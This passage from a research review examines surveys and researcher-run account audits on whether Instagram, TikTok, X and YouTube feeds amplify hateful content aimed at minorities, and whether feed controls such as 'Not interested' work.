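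Users elsewhere report similar experiences. For YouGov's *Exploring how internet users navigate sensitive and harmful content* (2026), a study for the UK communications regulator, Ofcom, 75 adults spent five days in October 2025 answering questions and uploading examples of posts they disliked or found troubling. YouGov deliberately chose a sample in which 62 participants belonged to groups often targeted by hate. Most participants thought that the available controls helped for a short time but didn't change their feeds for good. A white man of 22 said that the same content kept returning "regardless of how many times you click 'not interested'". The complaint isn't limited to minorities or to hate, since participants also made it about repetitive adverts and gloomy news, but for minority users the recurring posts may be attacks on them.

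Many participants in both British studies believed that any reaction to a post, including an angry one, spreads it further. They were largely right about replies, as X's former head of product has conceded. Some of YouGov's participants also avoided looking at unpleasant posts for long, which makes sense wherever the ranking counts viewing time.

People are wrong to extend the theory to controls that are meant to count against a post, such as blocking and reporting. One man in the YouGov study described his response to an upsetting headline as "no blocking, no reporting, no lingering". Not lingering probably helped him, but by not blocking or reporting he withheld the clearest signals he could have given. Most adults who encounter online hate also ignore it, according to *New findings show online hate spreads harm far and wide*, from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

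Many people in targeted groups want to see some of this material, which complicates the complaint about control even further. When YouGov's researchers raised the idea of filtering out hate aimed at a participant's own group, some participants welcomed it, but more wanted to keep seeing such posts. They wanted to know what people were saying about them, argue back, or support whoever was under attack. A 32-year-old British Indian woman would have preferred not to see racist posts, but chose to keep seeing them out of "know your enemy" logic. Several participants also feared that a filter would give platforms an excuse to leave hateful posts up.

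If a user monitors racism by opening racist posts and reading the replies, the feed may show her more of them. She would have chosen those posts without enjoying them, and would probably see them more often than she wanted. However, YouGov asked about hypothetical filters, and participants much preferred a warning screen they could click through, which would let them decide post by post.

### Do minorities see more than other people?

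Ofcom (2026) had YouGov survey a nationally representative sample of 4,443 UK adults in February 2026, which allows a comparison between targeted groups and adults overall that isn't possible in studies made up mostly of people from targeted groups. Among adult internet users, 77% said they had encountered hateful content online in the previous year, and 58% said they had seen it every week. The figure for the year was 85% among people from minority ethnic groups and 90% among LGBTQ+ adults. The most common targets were asylum seekers, followed by people born outside the UK and minority ethnic groups.

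The gaps for particular types of hate are more revealing than the overall figures:

| Type of hate seen in the past year | Targeted group | Other respondents | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist | 69% (minority ethnic) | 57% | 12 |
| Homophobic | 78% (LGBTQ+) | 47% | 31 |
| Transphobic | 78% (LGBTQ+) | 50% | 28 |
| Sexist | 61% (women) | 53% (men) | 8 |

Most people encounter racist content, whatever their ethnicity. The gap between LGBTQ+ adults and other adults in seeing homophobic content is far wider, and Ofcom's summary doesn't explain why. Age probably contributes to both gaps, since LGBTQ+ and minority ethnic adults in the UK are each younger on average than other adults, and 90% of all 18- to 24-year-olds had encountered hate. Comparing people of the same age would show how much of each gap remains.

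Women and men were almost equally likely to have seen hate of any kind (78% and 76%), so a general difference in how much hate they encounter can't easily explain why more women reported sexist content. Either women's feeds contain more of it, or women notice and remember more of what is there.

Ofcom's summary also doesn't specify where people encountered the hate, so the figures could include news sites, group chats and comment sections as well as ranked feeds. Participants in YouGov's smaller study often named comment sections as the worst place. Figures from a 2026 Ofcom survey of children, published by the Lisbon Council (2026), a think tank, suggest that comments are also a growing source of harmful content of all kinds. Among 11- to 17-year-olds, exposure through feeds stayed roughly stable over time, while exposure through comments, which may appear under harmless posts, rose from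 14% to 21%. Exposure through deliberate searching fell to 1%, which the Lisbon Council takes as a sign that new safety duties have made such content harder to find.

American surveys also find widespread exposure but don't establish how it differs between groups. UCLA's *Adolescents’ Encounters with Hate on Social Media* (2026) analysed answers from 28,503 pupils aged roughly 10 to 18 in ten states, collected between February 2023 and June 2025. In the previous month, 79% had seen hate speech on social media, and 72% had seen hate speech about race or ethnicity. The published summary doesn't compare ethnic groups. Pupils answered during school assemblies on social media safety, where presenters displayed most of the results live. The safety talk may well have made them think of more examples. Heavier users were more likely to have seen hate speech, as they would be under any ranking system.

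Verasight's *How often people see unwanted or harmful content while scrolling* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll of 1,000 US adults that asked specifically about scrolling. In it, 52% said they came across unwanted or emotionally harmful material in short-video feeds at least sometimes, and about one in five said they did so on most or all occasions. But that category is broad enough to include both racism and car crashes.

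### Why the percentages are hard to compare

Reported exposure varies widely between surveys. According to Netsafe's *Online hate speech in New Zealand is becoming more targeted* (2025), about a third of New Zealanders see hate online, less than half the UK figure. In an earlier Ofcom survey, reported by Avery in *Listen*, an item for a local radio station, 14% of young users had encountered hateful content. Ofcom's 2026 figure for 18- to 24-year-olds is 90%. Changes in feeds can't account for all of that difference, though feeds may have become worse. The earlier survey covered four weeks, not a year, and listed hateful content among other harms that included bad language and unwelcome friend requests.

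The length of the period matters a great deal when a survey counts anyone who has seen at least one hateful post. Suppose someone scrolls past 300 posts a day, and each has the same small chance *p* of being hostile. After *n* posts, the chance of having seen at least one hostile post is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table gives the result for a feed in which one post in 10,000 is hostile, and for one with twice as many.

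| Period | Posts seen | Chance if 1 in 10,000 is hostile | Chance if 2 in 10,000 are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 2,100 | 19% | 34% |
| Four weeks | 8,400 | 57% | 81% |
| One year | 109,500 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A ranking system could double the number of hostile posts people see without visibly changing a survey's yearly figure. Weekly figures are more sensitive, but Ofcom's summary gives them only for adults as a whole, not for each group. The calculation also implies that nearly every regular user should see something hostile within a year, even at these very low rates. Since 23% of UK adults reported seeing nothing, some of them must have used social media very little, been shown unusually few hostile posts, or not noticed or remembered what they saw.

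Respondents also have to decide what counts as hateful or abusive content. UCLA's researchers told pupils that hate speech is expression by which speakers "intend to incite hatred" against a group, so a pupil who thinks a racist joke was only meant to be funny should leave it out. But in a survey question in 2024 and 2025, eSafety told Australian children that they could include things posted as "just a joke". Woodger's team asked about violent or abusive racial content, which could cover a clip of a police killing shared in protest.

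The Goldsmiths respondents were also not a random sample. People with bad experiences of racism online have more reason to click on an advertisement for a survey about it, which would raise the figures, but people who had left Instagram because of racism would never have seen the advertisement, which would lower them. Ofcom's sample was designed to represent the whole country, and 85% of minority ethnic adults in it still reported seeing hate, so high exposure among minorities is not just a product of how Goldsmiths recruited.

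Trends over time are also hard to establish. YouGov's participants felt that the amount of sensitive and harmful content had grown. In the United States, repeated surveys by USC's Neely Center don't show a steady rise in bad experiences. *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months* reports that the share of adults who had seen or experienced something on social media that affected them badly fell from one in three to about 27% in a year. In *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years*, Motyl found that bad experiences were mostly holding steady in data up to January 2025. These surveys cover more than hate, and they count only things that affected the respondent badly, so the figure could fall because people had grown numb.

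In the UCLA data, 30% of pupils said they felt "no emotion" when they last saw hate speech, and heavier users were more likely to give that answer. This suggests some numbness, but Woodger's team came to doubt such answers. Several of its participants called themselves desensitised, but when the researchers asked further, they heard about people who were overwhelmed and upset and had stopped responding because it seemed futile.

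All of the Goldsmiths data and nearly all of the Neely data predate early 2025, when Meta announced a retreat from its earlier safety practices. The *2025 Social Media Safety Index* (2025), from the US LGBTQ advocacy group GLAAD, calls the retreat "extreme". The surveys therefore describe Instagram and Facebook under stricter moderation rules than those that followed.

These surveys have no baseline, so they cannot measure amplification. Researchers would get closer to measuring it by matching survey answers to records of what each person's feed contained. Platforms have both kinds of data, and Facebook has long surveyed its own users.

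### Why people in targeted groups might see more hate

If the gaps in Ofcom's survey are real, they could have several causes other than a ranking system that favours hostile posts. The simplest is that members of targeted groups get hateful replies to their own posts. According to CommsRoom's *First Nations youth at risk due to hate speech online, research says*, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children were nearly twice as likely as young Australians overall to post their own videos or music, and nearly three times as likely to report experiencing hate speech. Posting more gives abusers more to reply to, but these figures can't show how much of the difference in hate speech that explains. Such replies can't explain much in the Goldsmiths survey, because only 13% of respondents had received racist comments on their own posts, while 73% had seen them on other people's.

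Interest in news about one's own group probably explains more. Of the Goldsmiths respondents, 69% followed people or organisations that promote racial identity or racial justice. Someone who follows a campaign against racism will see posts that quote and condemn racists, with racist comments underneath. A chronological feed would show much of this too. Ranking could still add to it by showing people who engage with antiracist posts all kinds of other posts about race, including hostile ones.

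The amount of hateful content also rises and falls with events. Some of YouGov's participants had seen Islamophobic abuse escalate after the 2024 murders of three girls in Southport. In the United States, severe online harassment rose by four percentage points in a year, according to ADL's *Online Hate and Harassment* (2024). The ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, links the year's results to the surge in antisemitism after the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023. When more people write hateful posts about a group, any feed that covers the subject is likely to carry more of them, even if its ranking hasn't changed.

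People in a targeted group may also be better at recognising hostility. A Jewish user is more likely than most to catch a coded reference to Hitler, and a gay man may notice a threat that a straight man would miss. Two people with identical feeds would then answer Ofcom's question differently, and the one who reported more hostility would be more accurate. This could explain part of the gap between women and men in reports of sexist content, and perhaps some of the much wider gap in reports of homophobia.

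Researchers could test recognition without the platforms' help by showing the same posts to people inside and outside a targeted group and asking each person which ones were hateful. If gay and straight participants flagged the same posts, differences in recognition could not explain much of the 31-point gap. The gap would then have to come mainly from differences in what their feeds contain or what they remember.

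## Tests with researcher-run accounts

Researchers can avoid relying on users' memories by running accounts themselves, by hand or with software, to see what a platform shows. These accounts are called sock puppets. The researchers know everything a sock puppet has searched for, watched and liked, but they have to decide what it does when a hostile post appears. In several of the best-known tests, the accounts watched or opened such posts.

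### Instagram accounts that searched for "synagogue"

For *A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram* (2026), the Nexus Project, which researches antisemitism, used a new account that followed only Instagram's official account. The group searched for "synagogue" and played some of the suggested videos, starting with an AI-generated one of Jews worshipping the Antichrist in a synagogue. In less than an hour, nearly the whole feed was antisemitic by the group's own judgement.

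Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Instagram’s Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds*, adds that the group had started several new accounts, and that verified accounts had posted over half of what appeared in this feed. She quotes the group as saying the feed changed after less than an hour of "watching a series of antisemitic Reels", Instagram's short videos. The search was neutral, but the account then watched hostile videos for a long time.

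Harrison Dupré, a reporter for the technology site Futurism, tried similar searches on two accounts. On the first, a search for "synagogue" returned a similar AI-generated video among the top results, and by the next day the feed was full of hateful posts. On the second, a new account, she searched for "synagogue", "Jewish people", "rabbi" and "Judaism". The first results mixed a travel video about beautiful synagogues with hateful memes and conspiracy theories. She didn't like, share or follow anything, but she tapped on some of the hostile posts and scrolled through a few of the accounts that had posted them.

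Conspiracy theories about Jews appeared in the researcher's home feed within 20 minutes and filled it within an hour. Posts disparaging Black people, Muslims and women soon appeared too. When she repeated her original searches, almost all the results were bigoted or conspiratorial. She decided herself which posts fit that description, though few people would dispute examples such as flattering edits of Hitler's speeches.

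Meta told Futurism that the Nexus Project's report contained "factual inaccuracies and misrepresentations". It said it had kept all its protections specific to antisemitism, and that the prevalence of rule-breaking hate on its platforms had stayed consistent since 2025. Even if prevalence did stay consistent, a few people's feeds could be full of hate while most contain almost none. Meta's prevalence measure also covers only posts that break its rules, and Meta repeatedly told the Nexus Project that the videos it had reported did not break them.

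Meta objected to the second test on the grounds that creating an account "to specifically engage with certain content" does not represent any genuine use. This is partly right, because an engagement-ranked feed would be expected to show more hostile posts to someone who keeps opening them. But a Jewish person new to Instagram might well search for "synagogue", and hostile posts were among the first results before Harrison Dupré had tapped on anything. Some people would open them out of alarm, as people in the YouGov study did when they monitored racism.

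Neither test had a comparison account. An account that made the same searches but skipped every hostile result would have shown how much the searches alone contributed. Another that searched for "cathedral" and opened the first few posts would have shown whether Judaism is a special case. The Nexus Project blames changes that Meta made to its moderation in January 2025. According to the group, Meta then stopped demoting posts that its systems suspected of breaking the rules. Those changes may be the cause, but a test run only after them can't establish that.

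An experiment on TikTok suggests how a feed could recommend attacks on Jews to people because they are interested in Judaism. For *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) wrote software that liked videos of a chosen kind and skipped the rest. After about 100 videos, an account that liked pet videos was getting three times as many of them as an account that only scrolled, and an account that liked sports videos was getting twice as many of those. But an account that liked sad videos on any subject got no more of them than the scrolling account did. The researchers suspect TikTok personalises by subject more than by mood. If Instagram does the same, it may treat a celebration of Jewish life and an attack on it as similar posts.

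This is only weak evidence about hostile content, because the test concerned sad videos and each run used a single account. TikTok could also combine subject and mood to some extent. When the software liked only videos that were both sad and about mental health, the account got two to three times as many of them as the scrolling account. Le's team lists hate speech among the subjects worth auditing but did not try to steer a feed towards it.

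Platforms often object that such tests use too few accounts. Brussels Signal's *Flawed methods or right-wing tilt* (2025) reports that TikTok dismissed a test of political content by the campaign group Global Witness as "the anecdotal experience of just three accounts". One account is enough to prove that a feed can fill with hate within an hour, but not that it usually does. Suppose that only 5% of new accounts that made these searches and opened hostile results ended up with such a feed. Three independent tests would then all find one only once in 8,000 times (0.05³). Harrison Dupré's two accounts and the one the Nexus Project described are therefore unlikely to be flukes, unless people ran many other tests that found nothing and didn't publish them.

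### Accounts that left hostile posts alone

*Algorithmic Escalation* (Marks, 2026) reports a test that the Combat Antisemitism Movement, a campaign group, ran with two new Instagram accounts in May 2026. One account followed mainstream wellness creators and the other followed mainstream fitness and self-improvement creators. Researchers used each account for 45 minutes a day on three days. They tried not to encourage hostile posts and engaged only with mainstream ones. When a conspiratorial or antisemitic video appeared, they recorded its link but did not like, share or save it.

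In its first session, the wellness account encountered what the group classed as coded antisemitism. Over the three days, 19 of its 59 recorded videos (32%) were coded or explicit antisemitism. For the fitness account the figure was 17 of 71 (24%), all on the third day. On that day, explicit antisemitism, such as translated speeches by Hitler, made up 31% of the wellness account's recorded videos and 18% of the fitness account's.

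These percentages are shares of the videos that researchers recorded and classified, which were probably a small part of what appeared. The researchers can't have recorded everything, because they recorded nothing from the fitness account on its first day. If a new video appeared every 30 seconds, the wellness account's three sessions included 270 videos, and the 19 antisemitic ones would be 7% of the total, not 32%. That would still be a lot of antisemitism for someone who had only followed health influencers.

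The group's own staff judged the videos and defined coded antisemitism broadly, including claims that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job and that COVID was a hoax. Many people would call these claims conspiracy theories but not antisemitic. The figures for explicit antisemitism are more reliable. The group published links to the videos so others could check its labels.

Recording the links may also have affected the feed, because a researcher has to stay on a video while recording its link. If they copied the link inside the app, Instagram may have counted that as a sign of interest. The accounts may therefore have shown some interest in hostile posts, though far less than the Nexus Project's accounts did.

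The Combat Antisemitism Movement called its test exploratory and acknowledged the small sample, according to Stub in *Instagram pushes mainstream wellness users toward antisemitic content, watchdog says*. The group chose wellness and fitness because those topics border on conspiratorial material, so an account that followed gardeners might have had a very different feed. Meta did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

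Marks found that the two accounts ended up being shown the same antisemitic themes and, in several cases, the same videos. One possible reason is that Instagram has little data on a new account, so it recommends whatever is popular with people who have roughly similar interests. Some antisemitic posts are popular. For *Engineered Exposure* (2026), Combat Antisemitism Movement collected 100 inflammatory posts that Instagram had recommended over four days in March. Together, the posts had more than 5.3 million likes. The group collected only inflammatory posts, so its collection doesn't show what share of recommendations were inflammatory.

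### Accounts that watched hostile clips on purpose

*Forced Feed* (2026), a report by the anti-abuse campaign group the Cybersmile Foundation, describes a test with eight new accounts on TikTok and Instagram, four of which posed as 15-year-olds. Volunteers scrolled for 45 minutes a day over three days without liking or commenting, but they watched each harmful video two or three times. Racism was the most widespread theme. Cybersmile says it appeared in the feeds of 90% of the accounts, presumably seven of the eight.

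By the third day, the share of posts containing harmful material ranged from 5% to 38% on adult accounts and from 1% to 18% on child accounts. Cybersmile also says that more than one in three posts on adult accounts contained harmful material by then, but that was true only of the worst account. These figures cover all kinds of harm, including violence and dangerous stunts, so the share of racist posts was lower.

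Rewatching may have had less effect than one would expect. The highest share of harmful videos on any adult account was already 34% on the first day and rose only to 38% by the third. One adult account was shown its first harmful video after 16 seconds, too early for rewatching to have caused it. This is some evidence that new accounts get harmful material before their users show any interest in it, although it doesn't indicate how much of that early material was racist.

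*We interacted with Nick Fuentes content on TikTok* (Little, 2025) describes a more deliberate test by the campaign group Media Matters. Its researchers interacted with clips of Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist streamer, and TikTok's feed quickly filled with pro-Nazi videos. They wanted to know what someone who sought out Fuentes would see next, so the result concerns how a feed might radicalise a sympathiser. It would apply to a Jewish user only if they also watched Fuentes, perhaps to monitor him.

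The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a British research group, set up ten TikTok profiles of 15-year-olds, according to The Jerusalem Post. Some had left-wing, right-wing or far-right interests, others followed male lifestyle influencers or the Israel-Palestine conflict, and two were neutral. Analysts watched relevant videos themselves for an hour and a half, then a bot engaged with content for 14 days and collected more than 5,500 recommendations. The neutral profiles provided a baseline that the Instagram tests lacked. ISD concluded from this and a test of the video site Rumble that recommendation algorithms expose British minors to antisemitic content. ISD's *Amplifying Antisemitism* calls for firmer enforcement of the UK's Online Safety Act.

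### Hostility to other minorities

Recent tests of this kind have concentrated on antisemitism. The nearest equivalents for other minorities mostly measure something else:

- **Anti-Muslim and anti-migrant posts on X.** Amnesty International (2025) concluded that X's design contributed to the spread of false and harmful posts about Muslims and migrants after the Southport murders. It reached this view by reading X's published code and policies, and did not use test accounts.
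- **Racist searches on TikTok.** Net Influencer's *TikTok search engine creates dangerous pathways between hate speech and targeted groups* describes an ISD study in which derogatory search terms brought up videos of Black people, Romani people and Arab or Muslim women. The videos often didn't contain the terms. This could lead abusers to their targets, but it concerns search, not the feed.
- **Right-wing posts on X.** Sky News ran nine new accounts with left-wing, right-wing or neutral interests for two weeks and collected 90,000 posts from their "For You" feeds. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that right-wing accounts had posted more than 60% of the political content. Many right-wing posts are about tax or energy and attack no minority.

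None of these tests was designed to measure hostility to LGBTQ+ people, although the claim that "Jews started LGBTQ" appeared in both the Nexus Project's feed and Harrison Dupré's. Researchers could just as easily run a new account that searched for "mosque", "Pride" or "asylum seeker" as one that searched for "synagogue".

### AI-run accounts on X

Morosini and colleagues ran a much larger audit on X in the weeks after the 2024 US election. They planned to use 1,120 accounts, but some failed X's verification checks and 826 ran. They collected over 200,000 exposures between 5 and 28 November, and each account was active for about 13 days on average.

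The accounts had 14 personas. Each combined an age, gender, location, race and level of education with one of the political types that the Pew Research Center uses to describe American voters. Before the experiment began, each account followed users selected from X's page of suggestions. It then browsed eight times a day for about ten minutes, four times on the ranked "For You" feed and four times on the chronological "Following" feed. For every post, software sent the text and a description of the persona to the language model GPT-4o. The model's output determined whether the account liked the post, followed its author, read the replies or ignored the post.

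The ranked feed amplified toxic posts by 39.2%, from a base of 3.9% of posts. The 95% confidence interval runs from 14% to 70%, so the direction of this effect is much more certain than its size. The feed also amplified polarising posts, which set social groups against each other, by 32.3% from a base of 14.0%, or about 4.5 extra posts per hundred.

The average hides a large difference between political groups:

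| Amplification in the ranked feed | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |
| Polarising posts | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Right-leaning posts | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning posts | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |

The toxicity scorer doesn't identify who is insulting whom, so the ranked feed could equally have been showing left-leaning accounts insults from their opponents or furious posts from their own side, which had just lost an election. The −4.0% for right-leaning accounts means that their ranked feed was about as toxic as their chronological one, which may already have contained plenty of toxic posts.

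Toxic posts already had an amplification of 37.9% on each account's first day. For polarising posts, the figure was 48.4% on the first day and 32.8% over the whole first week. It seems more likely that X gave new accounts a feed with a lot of provocative material, much of it from strangers, and then cut back on some of it, than that the feed became more provocative as it adapted to each account. In that case, both figures should have risen.

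The accounts' behaviour still limits how far the result applies to real users. They read the replies to 57% of posts, far more than most people would, and liked 6%. They could not reply, mute, block, report or press "Not interested". A person who finds a post hateful might do any of these, and X's formula heavily penalises posts for most of them. The audit therefore tested X's feed only for users who give no negative feedback.

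The baseline is also unusual because the chronological feed contained posts from accounts that X had suggested, and the AI-run accounts followed only 13 more during the experiment. A real person's chronological feed would probably include more friends, and perhaps less politics. For real people, the ranked feed could therefore amplify toxic posts either more or less than it did in the experiment.

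#### Changing the profile but not the behaviour

The most original part of the audit tests whether X treats people differently because of who they appear to be. This is hard to test with real users, because people of different ages or genders also behave differently. Morosini's team planned 80 copies of each persona, all with the same instructions, and divided them at random into four groups of 20. One group kept the original profile. In each of the others, the researchers changed a single thing that X could see or guess:

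- **Age:** they entered a different date of birth when registering the account.
- **Gender:** they gave the account a display name typical of another gender.
- **Location:** they routed the account's traffic through another place, so that its internet address suggested that the user lived there.

GPT-4o still received the original description, so a copy with a man's name and one with a woman's name would react the same way to the same post. Any consistent difference between their feeds must come from X.

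Across all personas, the profile made little difference. The team tested three profile changes against six types of content, and two of the 18 comparisons were significant at the usual 5% level. An older age raised the gap in toxic posts between the two feeds by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban location lowered the gap in polarising posts by 1.6 points. But about one in 18 comparisons would be expected to reach that level by chance alone, and neither result was significant after a standard correction for running many tests. Switching to a man's name changed the gap in toxic posts by only 0.1 points. This does not support the idea that X shows women more abuse in general, although the measure does not distinguish insults aimed at women from insults aimed at a politician.

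The team also analysed each persona separately and found 26 significant effects out of 252, about twice as many as chance would produce. The direction of these effects varied. X may therefore respond to age or gender for some kinds of user but not others. The researchers treat this as exploratory because each group had at most 20 accounts.

The experiment did not vary race among copies of the same persona. GPT-4o invented display names to suit each persona's race, so X may have inferred the race of some accounts from their names. Comparing different personas doesn't isolate the effect of race either, because all four non-white personas (two Black, one Asian and one American Indian) were left-leaning and all six right-leaning personas were white. The extra toxicity in left-leaning feeds therefore can't be attributed to race, especially since four of the eight left-leaning personas were white.

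The team also did not report hostility to minorities separately. It found too few of some types of polarising post to analyse on their own, so it pooled them all. The 39.2% figure is therefore good evidence that X's ranked feed was more abusive than its chronological feed in November 2024, but much weaker evidence about racist or homophobic posts. X has changed its ranking since.

### YouTube and the Kyrgyz language

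A feed can also harm a minority by crowding out its language, even if it shows no hateful posts. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) began with parents in Kyrgyzstan who feared that YouTube was teaching their children to prefer Russian, which has had high status there since Soviet times. Some of the team had spent about eight months with 15 Kyrgyz families in Bishkek, the capital. Of 74 videos the researchers saw children watch, 70 were in Russian. One family had blocked popular Russian bloggers to get more Kyrgyz videos, but got English ones instead.

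The team used automated web browsers inside Kyrgyzstan to find out what YouTube recommended. Each browser started with no history and ran only once. Students in Bishkek then labelled the languages in all 10,741 videos the browsers found. Two students checked each video independently, and a third settled disagreements.

The first test recorded the YouTube homepage that a new user sees. In Bishkek, Russian and Kyrgyz videos were about equally common. The mix was much the same in Kochkor, a village in a region where only 0.06% of people are native Russian speakers. As the researchers had suspected, YouTube's recommendations there did not reflect the language that people speak.

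The search tests used 144 popular terms, such as "car" and "fairy tale", in their original form and in Russian and Kyrgyz translations. Russian terms mostly brought up Russian videos, and Kyrgyz terms mostly Kyrgyz ones. But for words spelled the same in both languages, such as "TikTok" and "Harry Potter", the odds of a Russian result were nearly five times those of a Kyrgyz one. Many of these words are names from international pop culture, so the pattern affects children in particular.

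The browsing test is the most relevant to whether feeds respond to what users want. Browsers played ten videos chosen to represent a Kyrgyz-speaking child, a Russian-speaking child, or an adult who spoke either language. They then took eight steps through the site, opening recommendations or returning to the homepage at random. The Russian-speaking child profile kept getting mostly Russian videos, and the Kyrgyz-speaking adult profile mostly Kyrgyz ones. The Kyrgyz-speaking child profile got mostly Kyrgyz videos at first, but by the eighth step English videos and videos without words were both more common.

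Something specific to Kyrgyz children's videos made the preference for Kyrgyz fade. Random clicking would weaken any user's signal by adding videos in other languages to the history, but the browsers that imitated Kyrgyz-speaking adults also clicked at random, and their recommendations stayed in Kyrgyz.

Escher's team doubts the obvious explanation, a shortage of children's videos in Kyrgyz, because two channels alone offer over 1,300 hours of them. The team also argues that if supply were decisive, English would dominate, since it is the most common language on YouTube. Neither point is conclusive. Kyrgyz videos could still be a tiny share of the children's videos YouTube can choose from, and English did overtake Kyrgyz for the Kyrgyz-speaking child. The researchers accept that they haven't identified the mechanism and say supply and popularity are both possible explanations.

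After a browser played ten Kyrgyz videos for adults and then ten for children, to simulate a parent handing a phone to a child, its recommendations stayed mainly in Kyrgyz. Many were films that might appeal to both adults and children. Parents could therefore get more Kyrgyz recommendations by sharing a device with their children, although blocking Russian channels did not work for the family that tried it.

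This audit shows that a feed can fail to reflect a preference that a minority user has expressed strongly. It doesn't show that feeds favour hate, because Russian cartoons are not hostile content. The result may also not apply to other countries. When the team tried the same method in Algeria, YouTube mostly recommended Quran recitations rather than the French videos they had expected.

### How the designs compare

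| Test | Number of accounts | What they did with hostile posts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nexus Project, Instagram | Several, one described in detail | Watched them | None |
| Harrison Dupré, Instagram | Two | Opened some on the second account | None |
| Marks, Instagram | Two | Recorded links, no likes or shares | Two starting interests |
| Cybersmile, TikTok and Instagram | Eight | Watched them two or three times | Adult and child accounts |
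| Morosini and colleagues, X | 826 | Let a language model react, without blocking or reporting | Chronological feed, and copies with altered profiles |
| Escher and colleagues, YouTube | Over 1,200 single-use browsers | Did not study them | Other languages, ages and places |

The two academic audits are much better controlled than the short tests. Their large number of accounts helps, but the comparisons between accounts matter more. Running the "synagogue" test on a thousand accounts would show how often it produces a hateful feed, but not whether the search, the tapping or the newness of the account was responsible. A few dozen accounts, split into groups to test each of those causes separately, would be more informative.

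The short tests have other advantages. The researchers looked at the posts themselves, so they could catch coded and visual hostility that text scorers miss, and they counted hostility to a particular minority, which the X audit did not. Automated accounts also have practical limits. TikTok's bot detection sometimes stopped Le and colleagues' software from watching more videos, and they had to cut each run from the planned thousands of videos to about 150.

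No sock puppet behaves quite like a person, and a new account also lacks a person's history on the platform. Some teams take great care to make their accounts blank. Global Witness tested German political content on phones that it had reset to factory settings, according to Nieman Lab. A blank account makes it easier to tell what the platform does by default. But most people have used their accounts for years, and the platform has a long record of what they ignore and enjoy, so a hostile post that reaches a day-old account might never reach someone who has spent years watching cookery videos.

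Researchers could combine the strengths of these designs to test directly whether feeds amplify hostile content aimed at minorities. They could set up identical accounts under names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds, keep the accounts' behaviour the same, and have people from the targeted groups judge the posts. Escher and colleagues cite a study that tested recruitment software this way, by submitting similar CVs under different names. The software greatly disfavoured names associated with Black men. On social media, however, a name may matter less than what people search for and whom they follow, so researchers would need to vary those separately.

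Even that experiment would not show how many real users behave as the accounts did. The experience recorded in the Instagram tests is rare if few people who search for "synagogue" open the hateful results, but it could be common among people looking for Jewish life online if many do so out of shock or curiosity.

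## Whether "Not interested" and other feed controls work

Real users can tell a feed to stop showing them something, unlike the AI-run accounts in the X audit. When researchers tested "Not interested" buttons with their own accounts on TikTok and YouTube, pressing the button removed most of the unwanted videos. Young people told Woodger and colleagues that rejected posts come back, and they may still be right, because the tests mostly used subjects such as cooking and party politics, which are easier to detect automatically than hostility.

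### What the platforms offer

TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and X each have a button for rejecting a single post, along with a growing number of other controls. Meta's *User Control*, updated in March 2026, lists about 20 for Meta's platforms alone. These are the main ones for changing what a feed recommends:

| Control | Where it is | What the company says it does |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok: "Not interested" | Press and hold the video, or open the Share menu | Shows fewer videos like it |
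| Instagram: "Not Interested" | Three-dot menu on the post | Stops posts from that author and tries to demote similar ones |
| YouTube: "Not interested" | "More" menu beside the title | May adjust recommendations |
| X: "Not interested in this post" | Menu on the post | Recommends less of that type of content |
| YouTube: "Don't recommend channel" | "More" menu beside the title | Tells YouTube not to recommend the channel |
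| TikTok: keyword filter | Settings, under Content Preferences | Removes videos with chosen words, and optionally their synonyms |
| Instagram: word filter | Offered after pressing "Not Interested" | Hides suggested posts with chosen words or emojis in the caption or hashtags |
| X: muted words | Settings | Hides posts with those words from the home timeline and notifications |
| TikTok: Manage Topics | Settings, under Content Preferences | Shows more or less of broad topics such as sports and food |
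| Instagram: "Your Algorithm" | Icon at the top right of Reels or Explore | Shows more or less of any topic the user types in |
| X: topic snooze | "For You" tab | Hides chosen topics for a while or permanently |
| YouTube: custom feed | Top of the Home tab | Builds a separate feed from a written request |

The companies promise little for most of these controls. YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results* states only that the feedback "may be used to tune your recommendations". TikTok warned that its topic sliders "won't eliminate any topics entirely", according to Engadget's *TikTok is making it easier to control what is (and isn't)*. Word filters are stricter because they check whether a caption contains a specific word, although Instagram warns that its filter can take up to 24 hours to work.

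Some controls are also hard to find or closed to many users. TikTok's "Not interested" button sits behind a long press or under "Share". When X launched topic snoozing in April 2026, only paying subscribers could use it, according to IBTimes UK's *X 'Custom Timelines' Explained*. YouTube's custom feed works only in English in the United States. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" has covered the main feed since June 2026, but Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes it as available only in English.

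Users can also reset their whole feed. Instagram introduced this option in 2024 (Meta, *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset*, 2024), and TikTok lets users refresh their feed as if they had just signed up. A reset may not help with hostile posts, since new accounts can also be shown harmful content. One of Cybersmile's new accounts was shown a harmful video after 16 seconds.

The surest way to avoid hostile posts from strangers is to switch to a feed without recommendations. Instagram has a "Following" view that is not personalised, and it lets users pause suggested posts for 30 days. X also has a "Following" tab, which X's *Our approach to recommendations* describes as showing posts from followed accounts, but it does not specify that the newest appear first. People who switch also lose recommended posts they might have wanted to see, and they still see hostile posts that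 the accounts they follow write or share.

### The TikTok experiment

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested TikTok's "Not interested" button on videos about cooking, fitness and sports betting. They copied one account's viewing history to new accounts, so that TikTok treated the copies as users with the same past. They could then skip cooking videos on one copy and press "Not interested" on them on another, and any consistent difference between the two feeds had to come from that choice.

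In the first phase, an account built up an interest in a subject by searching for it, watching 25 of the results, and then going through 200 videos in its "For You" feed. It watched the videos on its subject to the end and skipped the rest within two seconds. Cooking made up 44.5% of the cooking account's 200 videos, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. The shares for betting and fitness were 44.5% and 38%, compared with about 1.5% without the built-up interest.

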